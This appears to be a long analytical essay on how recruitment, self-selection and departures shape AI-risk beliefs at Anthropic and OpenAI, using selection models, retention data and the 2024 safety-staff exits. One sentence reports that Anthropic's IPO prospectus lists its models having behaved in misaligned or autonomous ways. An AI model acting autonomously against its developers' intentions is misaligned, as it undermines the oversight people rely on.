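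The questions should name one outcome and one date and never change. It would also help to ask about risk under particular assumptions. In the May and June 2026 survey covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters judged the chance of harm under specific scenarios for AI progress. Staff could do the same. Two employees may agree about how dangerous a given system would be but report different risk beliefs because one expects much faster progress. Field's results suggest that such differences in expected progress explain part of the gap between roles.

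Linking each person's answers across years lets researchers tell stayers from entrants and detect changes with fewer people. Suppose risk beliefs vary as widely as they did among the 59 safety leaders, with a standard deviation of 24 points, and people's answers a year apart correlate at 0.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting that worry rose by five points more in safety roles than in capabilities roles, researchers would need about 220 people in each role. If they surveyed different people each year, they would need about 730 per role each year. The correlation is a guess, and linking helps more when people's beliefs are steadier.

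A single company may not employ even 220 safety staff, so several companies might have to run the survey together. Non-response would still be a problem, perhaps a worse one than in Grace's surveys, because employees may fear that a candid answer could reach their manager. But the organisers would have a full list of staff, with each person's team and start date, so they could check whether non-respondents worked in safety or capabilities, and whether people who stopped answering had been unusually worried in their last response.

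## Anthropic: founded by people who left OpenAI, and how it hires

Nobody has published a survey of that kind from Anthropic. The company is still a useful case because it was founded by people who left OpenAI and has since grown very fast, so selection could have done a lot to shape what its staff believe.

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research. He, his sister Daniela and about a dozen colleagues had left by late 2020 to found Anthropic, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian site that summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* also counts a dozen people besides the siblings, but dates their departure to 2021, the year Anthropic started. Anthropic has seven co-founders, including Tom Brown, lead author of the paper introducing OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work.

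OpenAI announced in December 2020 that the departing group planned a project with more research and less product development. Amodei presented the new company in mid-2021, with $124 million in funding. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) contrasted OpenAI's description of its work as "research and deployment" with Anthropic's "safety and research". Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that Amodei had left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. NDTV later reported that he left over differences in vision and approach.

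The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, also gives safety as a reason but adds fights over power and credit. One early dispute was about whether OpenAI might someday sell AGI to governments. According to The Decoder, Dario Amodei found the idea unacceptable, but Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, did not. Amodei later tried to keep Brockman away from the language models, and felt that he himself got too little recognition. In March 2020 Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked his executives to review one another. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power to create bureaucracy, and she rebutted him point by point. According to eWeek, Dario Amodei would have stayed if he could report directly to the board and never work with Brockman again, but OpenAI rejected both conditions.

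Most of these details seem to come from the same investigation, so other outlets repeating them doesn't independently confirm them. If the details are right, neither of Amodei's conditions was directly about safety, though reporting to the board might have given him more say over safety.

How the departures affected the average level of worry at OpenAI depends on why people left. If the dozen colleagues left because they found OpenAI reckless, they were probably more worried than the people who stayed, so the average would have fallen. If they left because they liked working for Amodei, their beliefs about risk may have been typical, in which case the average wouldn't have changed. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly, but nobody published the group's estimates from when they left.

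Suppose OpenAI had 150 staff at the time, and the fourteen who left put the risk 20 points higher than everyone else. Their exit would have lowered OpenAI's mean by 1.9 points. The same fourteen people were Anthropic's whole staff at the start, so its mean would have started 20 points above OpenAI's new one.

Besides their concern about danger, the founders shared a belief in scaling. Amodei thought that making models larger would greatly improve them, as NDTV notes, and most of the OpenAI collaborators who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic had worked directly on scaling or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3. Someone who expects large models to become extremely powerful has reason both to fear them and to build them. The safety researchers in Field's survey similarly combined worry with confidence in existing methods.

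### What a move does to two averages

When people move between the two companies, each company's average estimate of the risk may change in a confusing way. Suppose company A employs three people who put the risk at 5%, 10% and 30%, and company B employs two who put it at 40% and 50%. One person moves from A to B, and nobody changes their mind.

| Who moves | A's mean | B's mean | Mean of all five |
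|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15% | 45% | 27% |
| The person at 30% | 7.5% | 40% | 27% |
| The person at 10% | 17.5% | 33.3% | 27% |
| The person at 5% | 20% | 31.7% | 27% |

When the person at 30% moves from A to B, both companies' averages fall, because that person was more worried than the average at A but less worried than the average at B. The mean of all five stays at 27% because the more worried company now employs three of them rather than two. Statisticians call the opposite case, in which both averages rise, the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

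Someone who surveyed A and B before and after the move would find that average worry had fallen at both, and might conclude that the industry was becoming less worried. Similarly, a researcher who is much more worried than most of OpenAI's staff could lower the average at Anthropic by joining it. Moves between AI companies can't affect the industry's average, which changes only when people enter the industry, leave it or change their minds.

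### Who accepts an offer

Hiring from outside can do much more, because candidates sort themselves before they start. Suppose a company's candidates have normally distributed risk beliefs, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and only those below 10% accept an offer. The average belief of those who join is then

E[X | X < μ] = μ − σ√(2/π) = 10 − 5 × 0.798 ≈ 6.0%.

If a second company recruits from the same candidates and only those above 10% accept, its entrants average 14%. The two groups of entrants differ by eight percentage points, though neither company has changed anyone's mind. The table includes some other rules.

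| Who joins | Share of candidates | Mean belief | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 10% | 5.0 points |
| Those below 10% | 50% | 6.0% | 3.0 points |
| Those above 10% | 50% | 14.0% | 3.0 points |
| Those above 15% | 16% | 17.6% | 2.2 points |
| Those between 5% and 15% | 68% | 10% | 2.7 points |

The filter in the last row leaves the average unchanged but removes nearly half of the spread. A company might get this result if it deterred both people who dismiss the danger and people who think nobody should build the technology.

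Real candidates also care about pay, location and the work, so risk belief alone doesn't determine who accepts. If half of them accept, and willingness to accept has a correlation of −0.5 with risk belief, the entrants average 8% rather than 6%. At −0.2 they average 9.2%. In reality, most people give low risk estimates and a few give very high ones, so the beliefs aren't normally distributed. A company that attracts those few could end up with a higher average than the table shows.

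### Van den Steen on choosing employers and choosing staff

People choose an employer partly for its risk level and partly because they think its plan will work. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004), the economist Eric Van den Steen used a model to show that someone who picks the option they think most likely to succeed is more likely to overrate it than underrate it.

Suppose five companies each have a plan for making AI safe, and each plan has a 50% chance of working. A researcher's estimates of those chances are right on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. She joins the company whose plan she rates highest. On average, she will rate that plan at about 62%, although it is no better than the others. With only two companies to choose from, she would rate the chosen plan at about 56%.

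The effect grows with uncertainty. If the standard deviation of her errors were 20 points, her favourite of the five would average about 73%. The Dartmouth (2017) describes a study in which Daniel Feiler, Jordan Tong and Anastasia Ivantsova found that the less certain people are about the value of their options, the more they tend to overestimate the one they choose. Plans for controlling systems that don't exist yet are extremely uncertain.

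A researcher who knew about this effect could correct for it by lowering her estimate of the option she favours. People in Van den Steen's model don't do this, because they have different prior beliefs and each regards their own as correct. They also tend to credit success to their own choice and blame failure on outside factors.

This model concerns employees' confidence in their employer rather than their estimate of the overall risk. An Anthropic researcher can put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and still overrate Anthropic's ability to reduce it. A survey could test for this by asking employees at several companies to estimate, for each company, how likely a catastrophe would be if it were the first to build AGI. If Van den Steen's mechanism is at work, employees will tend to give their own company a lower probability than outsiders do.

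Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, turned to managers. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. A manager has to leave an employee to choose between two approaches, exactly one of which will work. The manager gives the first approach a probability p. An employee who agrees will choose it, while one who disagrees will choose the other, which the manager gives a probability of 1 − p. To the manager, hiring someone who agrees is therefore worth

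p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Agreement adds nothing to the manager's estimate of the chance of success when p = 0.5, but it adds 40 percentage points at 0.7 and 80 at 0.9. Managers with strong beliefs should therefore care most about agreement, especially when filling jobs that involve important decisions. In Schneider's account, members tend to admit people like themselves because they like them. Van den Steen's managers prefer people who share their beliefs because they expect them to make better decisions, whether or not they like them.

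For the same reason, candidates avoid managers whose approach they think is wrong, since working under them looks like a waste of time. The 2010 model also includes learning, or socialisation rather than selection, in which staff who work on the projects their manager picks see the same results and draw similar conclusions. Shared beliefs can then survive turnover because newcomers go through the same process.

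If the model applies to Anthropic, agreement should be strongest among senior researchers and executives, and weaker in jobs where beliefs about AI don't affect the work. Van den Steen also found that older and more successful firms should have stronger cultures, so a strong culture could be a result of success rather than its cause. Anthropic's commercial success is therefore poor evidence that its shared beliefs are correct, or even that they helped it succeed.

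### How the two companies screen for their missions

Both companies tell candidates a lot about what they expect them to believe. In its published values, Anthropic asks staff to keep AI's unprecedented risks and benefits in mind and to put the mission first. On its application forms, it has asked candidates why they want to work there and suggested an answer of 200 to 400 words. Candidates also describe a separate interview about culture and values.

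OpenAI published a charter in 2018 that commits it to making AGI benefit everyone. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2020 that employees' pay depended partly on how well they had absorbed the charter. In 2023 the company listed "AGI focus" first among the values on its careers page and told candidates that anything that didn't help build safe, beneficial AGI was out of scope.

Both companies select for agreement with a mission, but neither mission requires a particular estimate of the risk. A candidate who puts the risk at 2% could write Anthropic a sincere essay about the benefits of careful development. Someone who puts it at 80% may well think Anthropic shouldn't exist, and so never apply. The filter is therefore probably more like the band in the last row of the table than a simple cut-off, though the band may cover higher estimates at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

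Candidates can also work out what an interviewer hopes to hear. Suppose interviewers want worried people and hire the half of candidates who seem most worried, but the interviewers' impressions correlate at only 0.5 with what candidates believe. The entrants will then average 12% rather than 14%. Self-selection doesn't have this problem, because candidates know their own beliefs. A company's reputation may therefore sort its staff more strongly than its interviews do.

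### Movement between the companies since 2021

Several other senior people have since moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, joined in May 2024 after accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, followed in August 2024 but left about six months later. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, joined in early 2026.

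These prominent cases can't show how common such moves are. The best-known broader figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour (reported in Fortune, 2025).

| Company | Staff still there after two years |
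|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

The Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If people leave at a steady rate, 80% retention over two years means losing about 11% a year, and 67% means about 18%.

SignalFire benefits when these numbers are striking, because they make Beacon AI, the data platform behind its reports, look valuable. The firm invests in start-ups and uses the platform to spot talent and help the companies it backs to hire. The rankings also depend on the measure and the companies included. In SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon are best at keeping their engineering talent, while Anthropic stands out for growth.

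The transfer ratios are also hard to interpret. If they compare the numbers of people who moved, the larger company will lose more people even when employees at both are equally likely to switch. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, for example, equal likelihood would produce a ratio of 3 to 1, so a ratio of 8 to 1 would mean that an OpenAI engineer was about 2.7 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer. SignalFire itself said that some of the flow was to be expected, because Anthropic was the hot new start-up and DeepMind had a larger, long-serving team.

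These figures don't measure what anyone believed. The same pattern would appear if engineers thought Anthropic was safer, preferred its products, or expected its shares to rise. TechRepublic notes that Amodei refused to match the salaries Meta was offering, which suggests that money wasn't the only reason, although shares in a fast-growing company can be worth more than a salary.

Stock options can also keep people from leaving. Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than their exercise price at the end of June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. About $48 billion of that was in options that holders could not yet exercise. An employee who has lost faith in the mission may still wait for the options to vest, so high retention is weak evidence that employees believe in it. If Anthropic's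 planned stock market listing makes it easier for early staff to sell, some who had wanted to leave but stayed for the money may go, and others may leave because they are rich.

### A company made mostly of recent recruits

Anthropic's growth affects the average belief among its staff more than its exchanges of staff with OpenAI do. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to an IBTimes UK report on the registration statement Anthropic filed on 26 October. So at least 4,360 of the 5,300, or 82%, joined within those 21 months. Even if the roughly fourteen people who came from OpenAI at the start had all stayed, they would make up only about 0.3% of the staff.

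With so many recruits, the company's average estimate of the risk now depends mostly on them. Suppose all 940 earlier employees stayed and put the risk at 30%. The company's average would fall to 13.5% if the recruits averaged 10%, and to 21.8% if they averaged 20%.

A strict filter becomes harder to keep at this pace. In the earlier example, only 16% of candidates put the risk above 15%. To hire 4,360 of them, Anthropic would need about 27,500 otherwise suitable candidates, all willing to accept. If it took anyone who put the risk above 10%, it would need about 8,700. A growing company can attract more worried candidates by becoming better known, but it's also under pressure to be less selective.

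Growth changes the mix of jobs too. SignalFire (2026) found that the leading AI companies increasingly resemble large technology companies, especially in sales, marketing and design. Human resources and recruiting account for 9.2% of staff at the six companies it studied, finance 5.1% and legal work 2.3%. If Anthropic matches those averages, about 880 of its employees work in these three areas. Many of them presumably joined for a good job in finance or law rather than because of their views on AI risk, much as Billsberry's applicants to utility companies chose a kind of work rather than an employer.

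Anthropic hires more people than it loses, at least among engineers. OODA Loop cites SignalFire data in which the company hired 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. At Anthropic's ratio, a firm with 1,000 engineers that lost 100 would hire 268, and the recruits would make up 23% of its engineers.

### Should worried people take these jobs?

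The simplest argument for joining is that if worried people avoid AI companies, the companies will fill the jobs with people who are less worried. In the calculation above, when everyone who puts the risk above 10% refuses to join, the average estimate among new hires is 6% instead of 10%. Worried employees may notice dangers that others miss, argue for delays, do safety research with access to the newest models, or tell outsiders when something goes wrong.

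The main objection is that a good employee also speeds the company up. Suppose a company wants to hire 100 people from 1,000 candidates whose ability is unrelated to their risk beliefs. It can take the best tenth, who will average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in ability. If the more worried half refuse to apply, it must take the best fifth of the remaining 500, who average 1.40. The boycott makes the recruits four points less worried and about a third of a standard deviation less able. Whether that trade is good depends on the role. In a capabilities role, the extra ability directly helps build stronger systems, while in a safety role it may mostly help make them safer.

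80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to reduce large-scale risks, says that work at a leading AI company could be very valuable but could also be harmful, depending on the company and the role. It is more positive about safety and security jobs than about jobs that mainly advance capabilities. When it asked people in the field for anonymous advice on whether to take capabilities roles, they disagreed.

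Critics think this approach is too generous to the companies. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board because the company had shown it couldn't be trusted. 80,000 Hours kept OpenAI's safety and security roles on the board. The disagreement is largely about whether safety staff can change what a company does. If they can't, their work may mostly help the company sell its products and defend its reputation.

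Safety and capabilities roles also overlap. Methods that make a model follow its developers' intentions can also make it more useful to customers, which brings in revenue for training the next model. Someone who joins for safety may therefore speed up the race without taking a capabilities role. But if customers prefer safer models, rivals may have to copy the methods.

Another worry is that people who join will come to think like their colleagues. This lowers the average estimate of risk only if newcomers adapt more than their colleagues do. If a newcomer who puts the risk at 40% and a colleague who puts it at 10% persuade each other equally, they might end at 35% and 15%, and their average stays at 25%. But if colleagues stay at 10% and the newcomer closes a tenth of the remaining gap each year, the newcomer will be at about 28% after five years.

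Newcomers may also adapt their behaviour without changing their beliefs. *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* (Li and Van den Steen, 2019) models how shared beliefs give rise to social norms and why people may enforce norms they privately disagree with. An organisation's norms can then diverge from its members' beliefs, and such norms are more likely in attractive organisations. At a company where most people seem worried, staff might hide doubts about the danger or about the company's plan, so what they say to colleagues is a poor guide to whether the job has changed their minds.

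The case for joining is strongest for a safety role that would otherwise go to someone less careful, at a company where staff can influence decisions. It is weakest for a talented engineer who would mainly make models more capable and has no say over their release. Someone considering the first kind of job could write down beforehand what would make them quit, and ask a person outside the company to hold them to it. That would guard against gradually adapting to the company, but not against a mistaken original estimate.

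### Why worried staff may still build frontier systems

Anthropic's leaders say openly that AI could be dangerous, and they keep building it. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* points out that Amodei called on AI developers to slow the release of new capabilities in September 2026, the same month the company launched its Opus 5.5 model. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, warned that AI could kill everyone.

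The first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's IPO prospectus is that its models have behaved in misaligned or autonomous ways and may do so again, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. But the blogger thezvi finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. He reads its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, which Anthropic says it must achieve or lose to its rivals. A company writes a prospectus for investors and regulators, so it is poor evidence of what staff believe, though it does show what they are working towards.

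Someone can believe AI is very risky and still have a reason to build it. If they expect a 25% chance of catastrophe if Anthropic competes and a 27% chance if it leaves the field to others, they have a reason to keep going. If they put those chances at 5% and 3%, they are far less worried, but the same reasoning would favour stopping. The decision depends on the difference between the two chances, while a survey of risk beliefs measures only their general level.

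Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI risk, but those who think its participation makes things worse are unlikely to apply. Its staff could therefore be much more worried than OpenAI's and just as willing to train the next model. Hiring more people like them would raise the average level of worry about risk without making the company more likely to stop training new models.

A change in the average wouldn't necessarily change who decides, either. The seven founders are about 0.13% of the staff, but they collectively control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of them are enough to settle an ordinary issue, Mint reports. Anthropic has said that it needs this concentrated control to reduce AI's risks, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The arrangement keeps thousands of recruits from diluting the founders' views. But employees have some power too, since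 by thezvi's reading they and the founders can together overrule the independent trust that elects most of the board.

Van den Steen's 2004 model makes the founders' reasoning harder to trust, at Anthropic and at every rival. People at each company have chosen the plan they rate most highly, so they will tend to overestimate how much their own participation helps. Staff at several companies could all believe the world is safer with their company in the race, and keep building for that reason, although at most one company can have the best plan.

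## The 2024 departures from OpenAI

OpenAI lost a second wave of safety staff in 2024, more than three years after Anthropic's founders left. People often cite these departures as an example of worried staff leaving an AI company while calmer staff stay. Far more is public about them than about the earlier split, including names, dates and rough headcounts. But nobody seems to have published a survey of how likely those who left or those who stayed thought a catastrophe was.

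### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his ability to lead. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, supported the dismissal. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors who were holding out reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). Altman returned within days, and Sutskever apologised for his role. Three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats, as Goldman reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

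Signatures from 97% of the staff are a poor measure of what employees believed about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that OpenAI's commercial prospects made employees' equity worth millions of dollars, so they had a reason to want Altman back whatever they thought about the danger. Some may also have signed because their colleagues had. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports around 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by Monday afternoon. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), couldn't confirm that all the signatures came from employees.

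Some signatories were clearly worried about AI. *End of an Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that Miles Brundage, who later advised OpenAI's leaders on preparing for AGI, was one of the first to sign. The article also draws on a conversation with a signatory who later changed their mind. Only 23 employees didn't sign, so if about 30 people were working on AGI safety at the time, at least seven of them must have signed.

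### Who left and what reasons they gave

William Saunders, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024. OpenAI had created the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. In April, the company fired two other members of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, resigned the same month. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law, also left that spring.

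Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team together, announced their resignations within hours of each other on 14 May. OpenAI disbanded the team that week and moved some of its members to other teams, according to NBC Los Angeles. John Schulman, who took over Leike's responsibilities, left for Anthropic in August. Brundage resigned in October, and OpenAI split up the AGI Readiness team he had led.

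| Person | Departure | Reason given | What others inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | Resigned, February | None at first | Concern about safety, since he later signed a public letter about AI's risks |
| Aschenbrenner | Dismissed, April | Leaking information, reportedly | The leak was a pretext |
| Kokotajlo | Resigned, April | Lost trust in the leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly | Little to infer |
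| Sutskever | Resigned, May | A project that mattered to him personally | Fallout from the board crisis, or alarm at something he had seen |
| Leike | Resigned, May | Products had taken priority over safety | Little to infer |
| Schulman | Resigned, August | Wanted to concentrate on alignment | OpenAI had become a worse place to do so |
| Brundage | Resigned, October | Limits on publishing, independence, and having done much of what he came to do | Executives weren't listening |

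Leike was the bluntest, saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). According to The Decoder, Kokotajlo told Vox that he had joined with substantial hope that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as AGI came closer, but had gradually lost that hope.

Sutskever's statement was almost the opposite of Leike's. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". People had been asking "What did Ilya see?" since the board crisis, and some took his exit as a sign that he had seen something alarming. He later founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, which suggests that he cared about safety, but doesn't suggest that he thought OpenAI was neglecting it.

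Brundage said in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he couldn't rank his reasons. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company, but OpenAI's had become too much for him. Obsolete speculated that the company's reported plan to restructure as a for-profit also played a part, and quoted a commentator's guess that executives weren't listening to Brundage's advice. Brundage still thought that most people who could work at OpenAI should.

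OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, so his case doesn't suggest that worried people choose to leave. If the leak was a pretext for firing him, the company was selecting whom to keep. Either way, his departure had the same effect on the average belief at OpenAI, because that effect depends on what he believed, not on why he was fired.

### From about 30 safety staff to about 16

The most quoted figure about these departures comes from Kokotajlo. In August 2024 he told Goldman, then a reporter at Fortune, that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on issues related to AGI safety and that about 16 were left. That is a loss of about 47%, which Goldman called "nearly half" and Obsolete later misreported as more than half. Kokotajlo didn't think the exits were coordinated, and described people "sort of individually giving up".

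Goldman describes AGI safety as work to ensure that a future AGI doesn't pose a catastrophic danger. Kokotajlo's group therefore leaves out people who worked only on making existing products safe, for example by stopping ChatGPT from writing malware. The boundary is blurry, because some of the best methods for controlling existing models came from AGI safety researchers.

Publicly named departures provide a rough check on the figure of 14. Goldman names ten people, including Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and the researcher Todor Markov. Adding Saunders, Kokotajlo, O'Keefe, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov makes 15, so the figure is believable.

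Kokotajlo's original figure of 30 is harder to verify. Leike had described Superalignment as a team of about 20, which would leave about ten AGI safety staff elsewhere in the company. The group lost 56% of its members if the true total was 25, or 35% if it was 40. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months before he gave the estimate, though he still had friends doing this work there. It is also unclear whether his count of 16 included any new recruits.

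In the response that Goldman quotes, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. The spokesperson did not dispute the estimate or offer another in that response. OpenAI had set up a safety and security committee in May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board.

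### What the exits and the hiring did to the average

Suppose the 14 employees who left OpenAI put the risk of catastrophe at 40%, and the other 756 of its 770 employees put it at 10%. These estimates are invented, but the headcounts are real. OpenAI had grown to 1,700 employees by October 2024, according to *Obsolete*. If all 756 stayed, the company added 944 people. Suppose these new employees put the risk at 5%.

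| Stage | Calculation | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | (14 × 40 + 756 × 10) / 770 | 10.5% |
| After the 14 leave | (756 × 10) / 756 | 10.0% |
| After 944 people join | (756 × 10 + 944 × 5) / 1,700 | 7.2% |

The departures lower the mean by about 0.5 points, and the hiring lowers it by about 2.8. Hiring therefore accounts for roughly five sixths of the fall, although the departures got most of the attention.

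This result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Hiring has the larger effect as long as the recruits' average is below about 9%. If the 16 remaining safety staff also put the risk at 40%, which is a more realistic assumption, the departures still lower the mean by 0.5 points and the hiring lowers it by 3.1. Other people must have left too. At the rate implied by SignalFire's retention figures, about 130 of the 770 would have left within eleven months, so OpenAI would have needed more than a thousand recruits to reach 1,700.

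The assumption about the recruits has some support. Fortune (2024) reported in May that new staff often came from product, sales and marketing, while earlier employees had come from AI research or safety communities. But a background in sales doesn't show what someone believes about risk. If the recruits put the risk at 10% like everyone else, hiring had no effect on the mean estimate.

The safety group's share of the staff would have changed much more than the mean, falling from 30 of 770 (3.9%) to 16 of 1,700 (0.9%) without replacements. Even if all 30 had stayed, the company's growth would have reduced their share to 1.8%. To keep it at 3.9%, OpenAI would have needed about 66 AGI safety staff by October, 50 more than Kokotajlo counted.

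### Why the loss could matter more than half a point

The calculation gives Sutskever the same weight as a new recruit in marketing, although he was the chief scientist and his vote had helped to remove Altman as chief executive. It leaves out the directors who lost their seats after the crisis, unless they were also employees. The board could still dismiss Altman, but three of the people most likely to do so over safety were no longer on it.

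Transfers within OpenAI don't change the company's average either, because the people who move are still employees. Aleksander Mądry ran the Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, until the company moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also moved to other work at OpenAI by April 2025.

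By then, three of the five senior staff whom OpenAI had put on its safety and security committee in May 2024 had left the company or changed jobs. OpenAI replied that its safety practices were still "really rigorous" and that it had brought governance together under an advisory group of staff. If that group can delay a release, it may now have the power to object that others used to hold. OpenAI's published framework doesn't name the group's members, so outsiders can't tell how worried those members are about risk.

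When a team closes, its members may also lose its budget. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) quotes a thread in which Leike wrote that Superalignment had been "struggling for compute" (computing power). Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised. Closing the team therefore took away less computing power than the promise would suggest, but it also removed the people whose job was to ask for the rest. Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

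Some employees are also more willing than others to object, and Hirschman worried that when leaving is easy, they are the ones who leave. In his farewell message, Brundage said colleagues were sad to lose someone who had often raised concerns. He thought people overestimated the downsides of speaking up, and told them it was their duty to do so. If they followed his advice, his departure might even have led to more objections. Kokotajlo was less hopeful, because he thought the majority's views and people's incentives shaped which opinions counted as reasonable at the company.

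Departures can also lead other employees to leave. Carroll Wainwright, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in May that the company would be poorer without Leike, and by early June Wainwright had left too. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon after him, and told colleagues it was unsettling to lose so many people who had shaped the company's culture.

Public criticism can also affect hiring. Obsolete argues that it pressures OpenAI to change but also discourages safety-minded people from applying. If the recruits in the example would have averaged 6% rather than 5% without the bad publicity, the publicity lowered the company's mean by another 0.6 points, slightly more than the departures did.

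If OpenAI's executives were already ignoring the safety staff, their departures changed few decisions. Kokotajlo thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, but he regretted not leaving sooner. Brundage expected to have more influence on policy from outside the industry. Their departures may have left OpenAI's staff less worried about risk on average and the public debate better informed.

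### Did the most worried people leave?

The 40% in the calculation is an assumption, and the gap between leavers and stayers may have been much smaller, since people who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think this was controversial among OpenAI's leaders. Altman had signed a statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If leavers put the risk at 20% and stayers at 10%, the departures lowered the mean by less than 0.2 percentage points.

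Many of the reasons people gave for leaving concern trust in the company's leaders. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, declared that Altman had lied to employees about what he knew of some of OpenAI's practices. Another former researcher wrote in an online discussion that untrustworthy leadership was a significant factor in leaving, but bad safety policies were not. Distrusting the leaders is a different belief from thinking the risk is high, though the two might go together, since someone who distrusts the people building AGI has more reason to expect a disaster.

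Disputes about publishing were also common. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. It also mentions Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left in August 2024. His best-known objection was to OpenAI's use of copyrighted material, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

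Steven Adler's departure is the clearest case of someone citing the danger of AI. He left in late 2024 after four years at OpenAI and wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He may well have thought the risk was higher than his colleagues did, but he blamed an industry-wide race in which even a responsible company has to keep up with rivals that cut corners.

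Selection also can't explain why Kokotajlo left. He arrived hopeful, lost trust while he was there and then resigned, so his departure began with a change in his own views. If his estimate of the risk rose over the same period, he would have raised OpenAI's average estimate slightly and then lowered it by leaving. Comparing the averages before he changed his mind and after he resigned would miss the rise.

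Salib, a law professor, argued that the departures themselves were cause for alarm. He wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place for someone worried about AI to work, since it had the best models to study and an insider could warn the world. He reasoned that such a person would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work. He found it implausible that the leaders of the Superalignment team left because the company no longer needed the team, since they could have moved to equally prestigious jobs making AI more capable.

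Salib's argument works only if leaving OpenAI means giving up the best chance to reduce the danger. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic and Sutskever to his own company, so all three could keep working to reduce it. A researcher might leave because another employer is slightly better for safety work, without believing that OpenAI has abandoned that work. Sutskever's case fits the argument only if he didn't mean what he said about OpenAI building AGI safely.

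### How many people would have left anyway?

People leave every technology company, so a list of safety researchers who left OpenAI is hard to interpret without knowing how often comparable staff leave. A LessWrong reader made this objection in May 2024 to a blogger there who had asked three chatbots to rank the current and former OpenAI employees who mattered most to AGI safety. More than 70% of the people the chatbots named had left. The reader asked one of the chatbots about AGI capabilities instead, and 60% of the people it named had left too.

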